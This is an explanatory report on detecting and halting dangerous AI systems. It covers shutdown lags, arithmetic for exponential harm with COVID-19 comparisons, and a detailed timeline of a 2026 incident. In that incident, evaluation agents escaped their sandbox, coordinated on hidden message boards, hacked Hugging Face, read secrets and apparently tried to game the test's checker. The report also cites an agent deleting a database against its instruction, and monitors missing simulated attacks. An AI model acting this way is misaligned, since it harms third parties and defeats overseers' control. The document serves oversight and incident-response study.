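# Can a society detect and halt a dangerous AI system in time?

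## The steps between a first warning and a shutdown

An AI system is dangerous if continuing to run or use it carries a credible risk of severe harm to many people. Halting it means stopping it from operating or stopping people from using it, whether by suspending customers' access for a day or by withdrawing the system for good. The company that built the system usually makes that decision privately. Public action begins when legislatures, regulators, courts or officials step in, or when citizens press for a halt through votes, protests, lawsuits or a refusal to use the product. Two events in the summer of 2026 made halting and detection practical concerns. In June, the AI company Anthropic disabled two of its models for every customer to comply with a government order, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In July, OpenAI (2026)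 disclosed that models in internal testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

AI systems are now widely used. Early in 2026, OpenAI reported 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge*. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026 in which nearly nine in ten of 1,719 respondents in 97 countries reported regular use of AI in at least one business function. AI systems can also complete longer tasks on their own. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a system can finish in half of its attempts, measured by how long they would take a human expert. The estimates have risen so far that METR now cautions that any above sixteen hours are highly uncertain.

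Some people expect a dangerous AI system to show signs of trouble early and somebody to switch it off. Axios's *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* quoted President Trump as saying that we "always have something to stop them." RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026) reported that Trump has also dismissed existential fears about AI as a hoax, and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that market incentives and legal liability are the best safeguards. Others expect people to miss the signs, dispute them or override them. In September 2026, several Anthropic researchers warned that AI acting outside human control could destroy humanity.

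Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, partly supports both sides. A cutoff at a single site is "probably technically trivial", he told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?*: "You literally unplug a cable." But he thinks companies have incentives not to use the switch, because they would lose business and fall behind their competitors. Much of the dispute is therefore about the steps before a shutdown.

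### Five steps, and who can take them

Five things have to happen between the first sign of trouble and a shutdown. Someone notices troubling behaviour and reports it to someone able to act. Those who receive the report judge whether the evidence is good enough. A person or body with authority orders a halt, and whoever runs the machines then switches the system off.

Specialists tend to use a shorter list. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) finds four steps across recent work on loss of control: detection, verification, response and recovery. Loss of control here means that an AI system acts outside its operators' authority and they cannot readily stop it, though Gruetzemacher keeps the term for the worst cases, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The list closely follows the standard routine for computer security incidents, and it suits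 an organisation that finds an intruder in its own network and is free to remove it. In public action, the people who see the warning signs often cannot order a shutdown themselves, so reporting and ordering become separate steps, and a warning can stall at either.

| Who | What they can see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Test results, usage records, staff concerns | Stop any model that runs on their own servers |
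| Outside evaluators | Whatever access the developer grants | Warn the developer, officials or the public |
| Victims | The damage, but often not its source | Protect their own systems, complain, sue |
| Regulators | What the others report or the law lets them demand | Order a halt where a statute allows it |
| Legislatures | Testimony, expert advice, press reports | Create or withhold the power to order halts |
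| Courts | Evidence that the parties bring | Impose or block a halt once somebody files a case |
| Voters | News and their own use of the product | Replace legislators, protest, stop using the product |

Developers have most of the information, and public bodies have most of the legal authority over anyone who refuses to stop. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that detection relied on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring afterwards, with limited checking by independent evaluators. That monitoring can miss attacks. Axios described trials at Anthropic, connected with the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6, in which an automated monitor faced 40 simulated attacks ten times each. It missed half of them every time and caught only eight reliably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*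 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers also have incentives to keep important information proprietary.

An employee who sees a danger may not know whom to tell. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses a hypothetical scenario to test the US government's readiness. In it, worried staff at a leading developer could have been important whistleblowers but did not know whom to contact. Qiao and colleagues found a similar gap in a more recent assessment of 24 countries, based on public information up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

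Whoever receives a report must first establish which system caused the event and who was running it. Only then can they ask how bad the event might get and whether stopping the system would help. If they conclude that it would, they still need the authority to order a halt, which legislatures rarely create quickly. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US Congress in the summer of 2026, would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products. In mid-September, Hall found that the bill was still in committee.

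### Three lags and a response window

The detection lag is the time from the start of dangerous behaviour until someone able to act recognises it. It covers both noticing and reporting: an engineer who sees something alarming but has no power to act, and tells nobody, has not ended it. The decision lag runs from that recognition until someone with authority orders a halt, and the execution lag from the order until the system has actually stopped. The response window is the time available before people can no longer contain or reverse the harm. If its clock also starts when the dangerous behaviour starts, a halt succeeds only when

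**detection lag + decision lag + execution lag < response window.**

Suppose an AI agent at a hospital begins leaking medical records, and after ten days the copies have spread too widely to recover. The hospital takes seven days to notice the leak. Its managers, the software supplier and a regulator then spend four more days arguing about what to do. Engineers cut the agent off within an hour of the decision, but this is a day too late. A faster off switch would have saved at most an hour.

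Arguments about kill switches are mostly about the execution lag, which can be very short for a model on its developer's own servers. Anthropic received the June order at 5:21 p.m. and announced the same day that it was removing access. Decisions are harder to speed up. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that the people involved may have to decide before they have all the information. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, so officials would have to settle that during the emergency. Chatham House, the London policy institute, thinks that improvising the entire response to an AI crisis would probably take too long.

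One remedy is to decide in advance what to do when in doubt. OpenAI did this after the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios. When its monitoring flags an agent, responders must pause the activity unless they determine within 30 minutes that the flag is a false alarm, meaning that the system was not dangerous. Such a rule makes a pause the default response to uncertainty, whereas most public decision-making defaults to further discussion. It also interrupts more harmless work. A company can tolerate that when the work is its own experiment, but if a regulator applied the same rule to a product with millions of users, each mistaken pause would cause far more disruption.

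Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may choose measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data leave society exposed. The warning scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* illustrates this dilemma, because the case for a halt becomes easier to prove as the levels rise, but the halt becomes harder to carry out. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in deployed systems, or several research findings that point to the same problem. By Level 4, incidents are widespread and the harm is measurable. At Level 5, corrective measures no longer work, harm has reached a large scale, and few options for containment remain.

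The hopeful view depends heavily on a warning shot, an incident serious enough to show a danger but small enough to leave time to respond. People disagree about whether the public and its representatives would act on one. Nobody knows in advance how much time a warning would leave, so officials cannot tell how long they can deliberate.

### Which systems outsiders can see and stop

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Qiao and colleagues define the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold for size or computing power. When customers reach such a model through its developer's servers, each sees only their own exchanges with it, but the developer can look for patterns across all of them and can cut everyone off at once. A government that wants to stop a model run this way has to deal with only one company. According to RTL Today, Hussein Abbass, a computer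 scientist at the University of New South Wales, considers an emergency shutdown "theoretically and practically possible" for a centralised system entirely under its operator's control.

Agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, for example by running code or operating other software, are harder to stop. Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto explained in the same article that whoever deployed an agent can stop it by cutting off its computing power. But outsiders may see only its effects on their own systems, with no indication of who is running it. If an agent has spread a self-copying program to other machines, defenders have to stop every copy at the same time, "device by device by device" in Papernot's words.

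An internal-only model is one that its developer runs but has not released to customers. One of the models in the Hugging Face break-in was an internal-only research prototype, which OpenAI deactivated afterwards. Switching off such a model is comparatively easy because no customer depends on it. Noticing a problem is harder, since customers and journalists don't use the model. The public finds out only if the developer discloses the problem, an employee or evaluator speaks up, or a victim traces the damage back to the model.

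Researchers everywhere can inspect an open-weight model, but it is harder to shut down than a closed one. Anyone can download its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run a copy that the developer does not control. Bengio and colleagues write that nobody can recall such a model after release, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it where nobody monitors them. Even if a court ordered the developer to take down the download page, every existing copy would still work.

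Open-weight models also limit what halting a closed model can achieve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts them 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that withholding a dangerous capability therefore delays its spread by a few months at best. They would rather governments invest in resilience, the capacity of hospitals, power grids and other systems to withstand and adapt to harm. This is a good argument against relying on halts to keep a capability from criminals permanently. It has less force against halting a particular system during an incident, when defenders may need only a few days.

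### Sudden incidents, misuse and slow harm

How long the response window stays open depends on the kind of danger, and so does the lag most likely to use it up.

A sudden incident can be over within minutes. In July 2025, in a case that Qiao and colleagues cite, an agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live database although the user had asked it to pause code changes. No outside authority could have stepped in between the command and the loss. The damage was local, but Gruetzemacher warns that some forms of loss of control could also happen faster than humans can decide. For such accidents, Gruetzemacher proposes circuit-breakers, automatic cutoffs that engineers install beforehand, like the trading halts on stock exchanges. Qiao and colleagues likewise want developers to prepare before release wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, by testing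 for dangerous capabilities, setting thresholds and keeping a means of human takeover, rollback and shutdown.

Misuse by people tends to unfold over weeks or months and is hard to spot among ordinary uses. Since April 2025 the FBI has recorded campaigns in which fraudsters use AI-generated voices to impersonate senior US officials and try to obtain money, sensitive information or access to accounts. The voice software in these schemes works as designed. A victim who recognises the fraud still may not know which product made the voice, so identifying the product can take up much of the response time. Halting the system also cuts off every lawful user, while the fraudsters look for another tool. Blocking the offenders' accounts may do more good, if the model runs on servers where somebody can block them.

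Harm that builds up slowly leaves the most time to respond. Qiao and colleagues put effects on employment and education in this group and recommend sustained monitoring with early adjustment. Bengio and colleagues report early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking. Even years of warning may not be enough, because the change is gradual and no single event marks the start of the trouble. Stopping also becomes more disruptive over time. Papernot expects computing power to become harder to use as a kill switch as businesses and institutions build AI into their work, because cutting it off would also halt their legitimate functions. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at Sorbonne University, considers this growing dependence a more concrete risk than a machine that develops a will of its own. Gruetzemacher counts extreme dependence as a form of accidental loss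 of control, in which people could become unable to agree to switch the systems off even though it was still technically possible.

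## How delay multiplies harm

A week's delay in halting an AI system may add very little harm or allow nearly all of it, depending on how the harm grows. Steady harm increases by the same amount each day. A medical chatbot that gives ten patients a day dangerous advice will have harmed seventy after a week and 140 after two. Exponential harm grows faster as it spreads, as when a malicious program copies itself from every computer it has infected, so delay multiplies the damage. Threshold harm causes no loss up to some moment and an irreversible loss afterwards. If a thief is copying a company's secret files, cutting the connection prevents the loss only if the copy hasn't finished.

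| Time until the halt | Steady: 10 people harmed a day | Exponential: 10 people at first, doubling every 3 days | Threshold: irreversible on day 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 70 | About 50 | No loss |
| 14 days | 140 | About 250 | No loss |
| 21 days | 210 | 1,280 | Total loss |

After one week, the exponential harm is smaller than the steady harm, so an official with time for only one problem might reasonably pick the steady one. Two weeks later, the exponential harm is six times as large.

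With threshold harm, officials rarely know where the threshold lies. The expected loss from waiting one more day is the whole loss multiplied by the chance of crossing the threshold that day. Weeks without damage are weak evidence of safety, because no damage occurs until the threshold is crossed.

### Doubling times and the response window

Let H0 be the harm at the start and d the doubling time, meaning the number of days in which the harm grows twofold. After t days the harm is

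**H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d).**

If the halt comes D days later than it could have, the harm grows from H0 × 2^(t/d) to H0 × 2^((t + D)/d), so the delay multiplies it by 2^(D/d). With a doubling time of three days, a week's delay multiplies the harm by 2^(7/3), or about five. This factor doesn't depend on t, so a week's delay multiplies the harm by the same amount whether it comes early or late, even though hardly any damage is visible during an early week.

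Responders can contain only so much. Hospitals have a fixed number of beds, and a security team can clean only so many computers. Call the most they can contain K. The response window, t*, closes when the harm reaches K, so H0 × 2^(t*/d) = K. Dividing both sides by H0 and taking the logarithm to base 2, which counts the doublings, gives

**t* = d × log2(K/H0).**

Suppose a self-copying program starts on one computer, the number of infected computers doubles every day, and engineers can clean at most 1,000. Ten doublings produce 1,024 infected computers, so the engineers have about ten days. If the number doubles every half day, they have about five. A team that needs six days to detect the program, decide what to do and carry it out would succeed in the first case but fail in the second.

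Extra capacity helps little. If the number of infected computers doubles daily, a team that can clean 2,000 computers has only one more day to act than a team that can clean 1,000. Slowing the spread so that the number doubles every two days would give the smaller team ten more days. Early infection counts also understate the urgency. On day five of daily doubling, only 32 computers are infected, about 3% of what the smaller team can clean, but half its time to act has passed. On day nine, 512 are infected and the team has about one day left.

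No harm doubles forever, because eventually there are no new victims left or people start protecting themselves. The formulas describe the early phase, and they treat growth as stopping as soon as somebody orders a halt.

### What a week cost in the COVID-19 pandemic

COVID-19 provides an unusually well-documented test of this arithmetic. Around 12 March 2020 the United Kingdom had reported 590 cases and ten deaths. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that people could not grasp how soon doubling would turn such small numbers into very large ones. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told MPs in July 2020 that the scientific advice changed when the doubling time turned out to be three days instead of six or seven. A week's delay multiplies the harm by about five when cases double every three days, compared with about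 two when they double every six or seven.

The closest match to the formula comes from *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues, 2022). The researchers fitted growth rates to confirmed cases in England between 3 March and 1 June 2020. Cases at first grew by a factor of about 1.21 a day, doubling roughly every 3.6 days. Daily growth slowed to a factor of about 1.06 after the government introduced voluntary distancing, and cases shrank under lockdown. The researchers then simulated the same sequence with both sets of measures starting a week earlier and found 74% fewer cases by 1 June, the same reduction the formula gives. When the measures start two weeks earlier, the simulation and the formula both give a 93% reduction.

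This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Arnold and colleagues built exponential growth into their simulation. The simulation confirms the arithmetic for an epidemic that grows at a constant rate until people intervene, but not that England's epidemic would have grown that way. More informatively, they estimate that acting a week earlier would have prevented about 34,000 deaths and cut the time needed in full lockdown from 69 days to 35. If that is right, delay raised the death toll and also lengthened the restrictions, which matters to anyone weighing the harm of acting wrongly.

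Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020) simulated the spread of COVID-19 among 3,142 US counties, including the daily movement of commuters. They fitted the model to reported cases and deaths up to 3 May 2020, then reran it with the changes in transmission that began on 15 March moved a week earlier. In the rerun, about 35,000 fewer people died by 3 May, a fall of 54% (95% interval 44% to 64%), so the week's delay multiplied deaths by about 2.2. This national figure averages places in very different situations. In the New York metropolitan area, where the epidemic was further advanced, the rerun gave 86% fewer deaths, a factor of about seven.

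Johns Hopkins' *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, a review of this study, objected to two of its assumptions. The modellers attributed every change in behaviour to official measures, although people also change their behaviour on their own. They also assumed that an earlier order would have worked equally well, although people might have been less willing to comply while the threat seemed small. The second objection also applies to AI, because a regulator who orders a halt after the first minor incident may meet more resistance than one who waits for a serious one. Enforcing an early order could therefore use up some of the time it saves. The estimate for acting two weeks earlier also varied between versions of the study. Johns Hopkins reported 83% fewer deaths, whereas Arnold and colleagues cite 89%.

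### The British inquiry's 23,000 deaths

In its report on political decision-making, *Module 2, 2A, 2B, 2C Report* (Hallett, November 2025), the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the lockdown of 23 March 2020 should have come a week earlier. According to the inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, this would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July, the best-known British figure for the harm caused by delay. The inquiry also found that earlier voluntary restrictions might have made the compulsory lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

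*Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021) estimated how the date of England's first lockdown affected deaths from COVID-19. The researchers modelled the spread of infection through the community, hospitals and care homes in seven regions. They fitted the model to deaths, hospital admissions, test results and antibody surveys, then changed the lockdown date. Locking down a week earlier cut estimated deaths from 48,600 to 25,600 (95% interval 15,900 to 38,400), while locking down a week later raised them to 132,800. In an earlier version, *The 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England* (Knock, Whittles and Lees, 2020), locking down a week earlier cut estimated deaths from 36,700 to 15,700. The estimate of deaths avoided was therefore similar in both versions, at 21,000 in the first and 23,000 in the second, although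 the estimated total rose by almost 12,000.

In February 2026 Britain's statistics regulator criticised how the inquiry had presented this result. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* objected that the report's executive summary overstated the certainty by saying modelling had "established" the reduction. The regulator had also learned from Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, that the simulation moved the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier along with the lockdown. The 23,000 therefore reflects an earlier start to the whole response, but the summary credited it to the lockdown alone. Connah conceded for the inquiry, in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, that "established" was too definitive, but said the finding on timing rested on all the evidence the inquiry had heard rather than on a single model.

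If the whole response had started a week earlier, the simple formula with a three-day doubling time would predict a death toll about five times smaller. Knock and colleagues found a toll only about 1.9 times smaller, and even the favourable end of their interval gives a factor of about three. Care homes probably explain part of the gap. The researchers estimated that infections there kept rising after the lockdown began, and that care homes accounted for 28% of COVID-19 deaths by 1 August. A lockdown that quickly slows one route of transmission may leave another open, just as cutting off an AI agent's main server would not stop copies elsewhere.

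Other research also gives reasons to distrust precise figures. *Estimating the effect of self-protection on transmission dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 in Germany* concluded that controlling transmission in 2021 required both official measures and people's own precautions. It urged great caution with such simulations, because they hold government measures fixed while the epidemic takes a completely different course. *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* found that the timing of an order changed the time to the peak of cases and deaths by only about a day on average, although the effect was stronger in places that acted late. This result doesn't directly contradict the others, because the time to the peak is a different measure from the number of deaths, but it suggests that the benefit of speed varies a great deal from place to place.

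The three national models imply that a week's delay multiplied deaths by between two and four. This is less than the textbook factor of five, but still a large increase for a week that officials spent mostly waiting for better information.

### How the United States lost sight of the virus

Much of the American delay came before any decision about restrictions. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began developing a COVID-19 test in mid-January 2020, according to the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services. At the end of that month, the continental United States had fewer than a dozen confirmed cases. WNYC's *CDC Report* explained that officials still had a chance to find infected people and concentrate their efforts around them. The first test kits reached public laboratories on 6 February.

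The kits did not work properly. HHS's *Summary of the Findings* (2020), based on an investigation by the department's lawyers, reported that laboratories could not validate them. In late February, nine CDC laboratory officials and an expert from the drug regulator were still trying to work out what had gone wrong, BuzzFeed News reported. The lawyers' investigation pointed to contamination in one laboratory. A later study found contamination in one component of the test and a design flaw in another, according to BuzzFeed News' *The CDC Blames Contamination And Design Flaws*. WNYC reported that officials had known the test was flawed and released it anyway.

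In terms of the response window, this was a detection lag. Officials knew the virus existed, but they could not see where it was spreading in their own country. About three weeks passed between the arrival of the kits and the meeting at the whiteboard. In that time, an outbreak that doubles every three days grows 128-fold, and one that doubles every six days grows about elevenfold. These figures are only illustrative, because the lack of tests means nobody knows how fast infections were rising. Working tests alone would not have stopped the virus, because officials would still have had to act on the results.

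People disagreed about how much the failure mattered. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *CDC’s early coronavirus test kits were likely contaminated, federal review confirms* (2020), Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said the government's response totally failed during those critical weeks in February. A spokesman for the health department said the country "never had a backlog of tests".

Testing expanded, but at first infections grew faster. Pei, Kandula and Shaman estimated that the share of infections that were confirmed fell from about 18% on 15 March to less than 10% on 30 March. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that limited testing and weak surveillance had also hidden the spread in Britain, and that by 13 March there were clearly several times more cases than officials had estimated.

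### Which AI dangers could double

Harm from an AI system grows exponentially only if existing harm causes more harm, as it can with self-copying software. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* (2026) describes how the Morris worm, a graduate student's program, halted a tenth of the early internet in under 24 hours in 1988, when no agency was watching for such an event. An AI agent that spread a similar program, or copied itself onto other machines, could cause harm that grows the same way.

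A contagious pathogen designed with an AI system's help would also spread exponentially, but at the pathogen's own rate. Switching off the AI system after the release would not slow the outbreak, so a halt would have to come before the release. For this purpose, the pathogen is a threshold danger, even though its harm grows exponentially.

Many ordinary harms accumulate at a steadier rate. A system that gives bad advice or treats some applicants unfairly harms people roughly in proportion to its use. If the number of users doubles every year, the harm grows exponentially, but a week's delay raises it by only about 1%. Fraud with AI-generated voices may increase quickly while criminals learn the method from one another, then level off as they run short of accomplices or easy victims.

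Other dangers have a threshold. An agent that deletes a database without a backup does all its damage at once, and the loss is permanent. Releasing an open-weight model with a dangerous capability is also irreversible. The GW Regulatory Studies Center worries about a less visible threshold, at which AI systems gain abilities such as deceptive reasoning before anyone with authority recognises the change. Crossing it might cause no immediate harm but could make later harm much harder to detect.

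Most of these dangers have no established doubling time. METR's task-length estimates have risen quickly, but they measure ability, and a system's ability can grow much faster or slower than the harm it causes. During an incident, responders would have to estimate the doubling time from their own counts, by dividing the time between two counts by the number of doublings. If they find 40 infected computers on Monday and 160 on Thursday, the number appears to have doubled every day and a half. But if they searched twice as thoroughly on Thursday, one of those two doublings may come from the search, and the real doubling time could be three days. Underestimating the speed of the spread is more dangerous, and this happens when detection falls behind, as it did with COVID-19 in March 2020. Waiting for a better count also leaves less time to respond. In the example of the program that doubles every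 half day, one day spent confirming the rate uses up two of the ten doublings available.

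## How long dangerous behaviour can go unnoticed: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

AI agents at OpenAI began exchanging unauthorised messages in May 2026, about two months before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own systems were responsible for the break-in. Both companies have since published dated accounts that show how long each stage of the response took.

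The agents that broke in were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep agents off the internet, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI used only internally, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

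Many of the tasks may have been impossible, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198.

### Three warnings before the break-in

On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note on an internal OpenAI service, asking other agents for a file that was missing from its task. Other agents found the note and added their own, which turned the service into a message board. By 26 May, agents had also reached the internet without permission. Around that time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some of this access.

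Training continued during this time. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), dates the start of training for a new, "highly persistent" model to 11 June. This model later drove the break-in, and during its training it had access to the same service and the messages on it. OpenAI afterwards found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had become more common during one of the training runs behind this model. The behaviour was therefore probably getting worse while the response was delayed in the weeks after the first sighting.

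The second warning came on 27 June, when security software flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the service and it went down. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day and found that agents had gained administrator access to the service. The company took the service offline, fixed the weakness and, as it later told METR, paused some evaluations. Rebuilding the service also happened to wipe the message board. OpenAI allowed the evaluations to resume on 7 July.

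OpenAI had already halted part of the dangerous activity but restarted that part four days before the break-in. According to the company, the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. The team in late May and the responders on 27 June had both seen it.

### The break-in and the search for its source

Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July (all times are UTC), and by that evening they had a new message board. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents were posting on it. METR estimates that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

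Agents first extracted internal data from Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July. That afternoon they began running their own commands there. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They copied private code and some private data. By then over 90% of the agents active on the message board had joined in.

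At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all those that METR had identified as the main coordinators. METR does not know why, but suspects that some outside process ended their runs. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so the stoppage cannot have been a response to it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) followed on 16 July. The company wrote that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole intrusion, but that it did not know which model had powered it. It had also informed law enforcement. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected its data.

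OpenAI's security software raised another alert at 12:03 on 19 July, this time about unusual activity on the company's own systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys, and took control of a group of research servers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a second internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's forthcoming Astra, gained administrator access that day using what earlier agents had left behind.

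On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them after a break-in at its own systems. Its evidence also included the name of an OpenAI server. The companies realised that they were investigating the same incident, and OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

### How long each stage took

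| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| First message until an OpenAI team notices | 12 May to about 26 May | About 14 days |
| Team's sighting until OpenAI understands its role in the attack | About 26 May to 20 July | About 55 days |
| Staff advise against stopping a run until OpenAI starts stopping runs | 27 June to 19 July | 22 days |
| Break-in until attribution | 11 July to 20 July | 9 days |
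| Last alert until OpenAI starts stopping runs | 19 July, 12:03 to 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |

Most of the delay came after somebody at OpenAI had seen that something was wrong. How long detection took depends on when the behaviour became dangerous. The alert of 19 July came 68 days after the first message, but that message was a request for a missing file, which was hardly dangerous. The alert came 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access and eight days after the break-in.

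The length of the detection lag also depends on what counts as recognising the danger. On 27 June, people who could have had the run stopped looked at the behaviour, correctly identified its cause and advised against stopping it. The following 22 days were a decision lag if that counts as recognition, but still part of the detection lag if the staff saw the activity without seeing the danger in it. Either way, a more sensitive alarm would have done little, because these people had already been alerted.

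OpenAI took longer to stop all the related work than to stop the first runs. It reported that it had shut down all work involving this family of internal models by 23 July. It then found one more version, which it shut down on 29 July, ten days after it began stopping the test.

### Where the days went

OpenAI already had a tool suited to this problem, called chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a second AI system reads the reasoning an agent writes down as it works, along with its actions, and flags anything suspicious. Before the incident, OpenAI monitored many training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents this way, but not the evaluations that led to the break-in. Those evaluations tested hacking ability with some safeguards removed, so monitoring them was arguably more important than monitoring the coding agents.

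Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said in Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) that analysing agents' logs "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring" and that he wasn't sure why leading developers don't do it. The amount of material may be part of the reason. Four people told Reuters that OpenAI often runs many tests at once, which makes it hard for employees to watch everything, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*.

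Some warnings did reach people, so the monitoring gap is not the whole explanation. OpenAI has not published a full account of why the sighting in late May went no further, and says it is still reviewing its practices. Its handling of the outage suggests one reason. The security team repaired the weakness, cancelled the stolen credentials, told the software's maker and restored the service, as it might have done after an ordinary intrusion. That response makes sense against an outside attacker, whom the victim cannot switch off, but these intruders were part of OpenAI's own experiment, which the company restarted two days later. OpenAI now concedes that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, so recognising it can take several specialist teams.

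Hugging Face worked out what the agents had done, but not who was running them. It noticed the intrusion with the help of AI software that sorts security signals, then used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The commercial models it tried first refused to help, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours what would normally have taken days. In its disclosure, it considered two possibilities for the model behind the agents, a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted open-weight model, and it assumed an attacker in both cases.

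For four days after that disclosure, each company had only part of the information needed to identify the attacker, since Hugging Face had the record of the attack and OpenAI had the agents. The server name in Hugging Face's evidence was ambiguous because it could have meant that the attacker had also broken into OpenAI. A legal deadline for reporting incidents would have helped little in this period if it ran only from when the developer learned of its own involvement.

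The discovery also depended on luck. The activity that set off the alert on 19 July targeted OpenAI's own systems and was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, there would have been no such alert. Hugging Face might still have followed the server name to OpenAI, but nobody can say how long that would have taken.

### Where the accounts differ

The published accounts agree on the main events but not on when the attack began. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face to 11–13 July. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, but estimated that the agents were inside its systems for roughly two and a half days. The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* help reconcile these dates, because about 4,900 of the actions took place on 9 and 10 July, when the agents were preparing the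 attack from elsewhere. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) treated the two and a half days as time spent in the system before the attack, but Hugging Face was describing the intrusion itself.

It is less clear when Hugging Face noticed the attack. On Thursday 16 July, the company wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July. But the Wall Street Journal reported that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which would put the detection on Saturday 11 July. Perhaps software flagged the attack at the weekend and people understood it on Monday. Hugging Face afterwards changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

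The accounts also conflict over when the companies first spoke. In Reuters' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, sources said that OpenAI did not notice the hacking for a week. Four people, including Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf, told Reuters that the companies first communicated on 20 July, but OpenAI says it made contact on 17 July. Both could be true if the earlier contact was a routine customer enquiry that never reached the people Reuters interviewed. That contact would make little difference to the attribution lag, since OpenAI was then asking as a possible victim.

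OpenAI published two accounts of the incident on the same day, and they differ in tone. OpenAI concedes in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and says in the shorter summary that they "should have".

METR and OpenAI describe the agents' motive differently. In its technical report, OpenAI presents the attack mainly as an attempt to find the test's solutions. METR concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the test was scored, since many had already worked out the answers and believed that a checker would reject them for cheating. In fact, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The difference matters for monitoring because a company that looks only for stolen answers could miss agents that already have the answers and are trying to hide how they got them.

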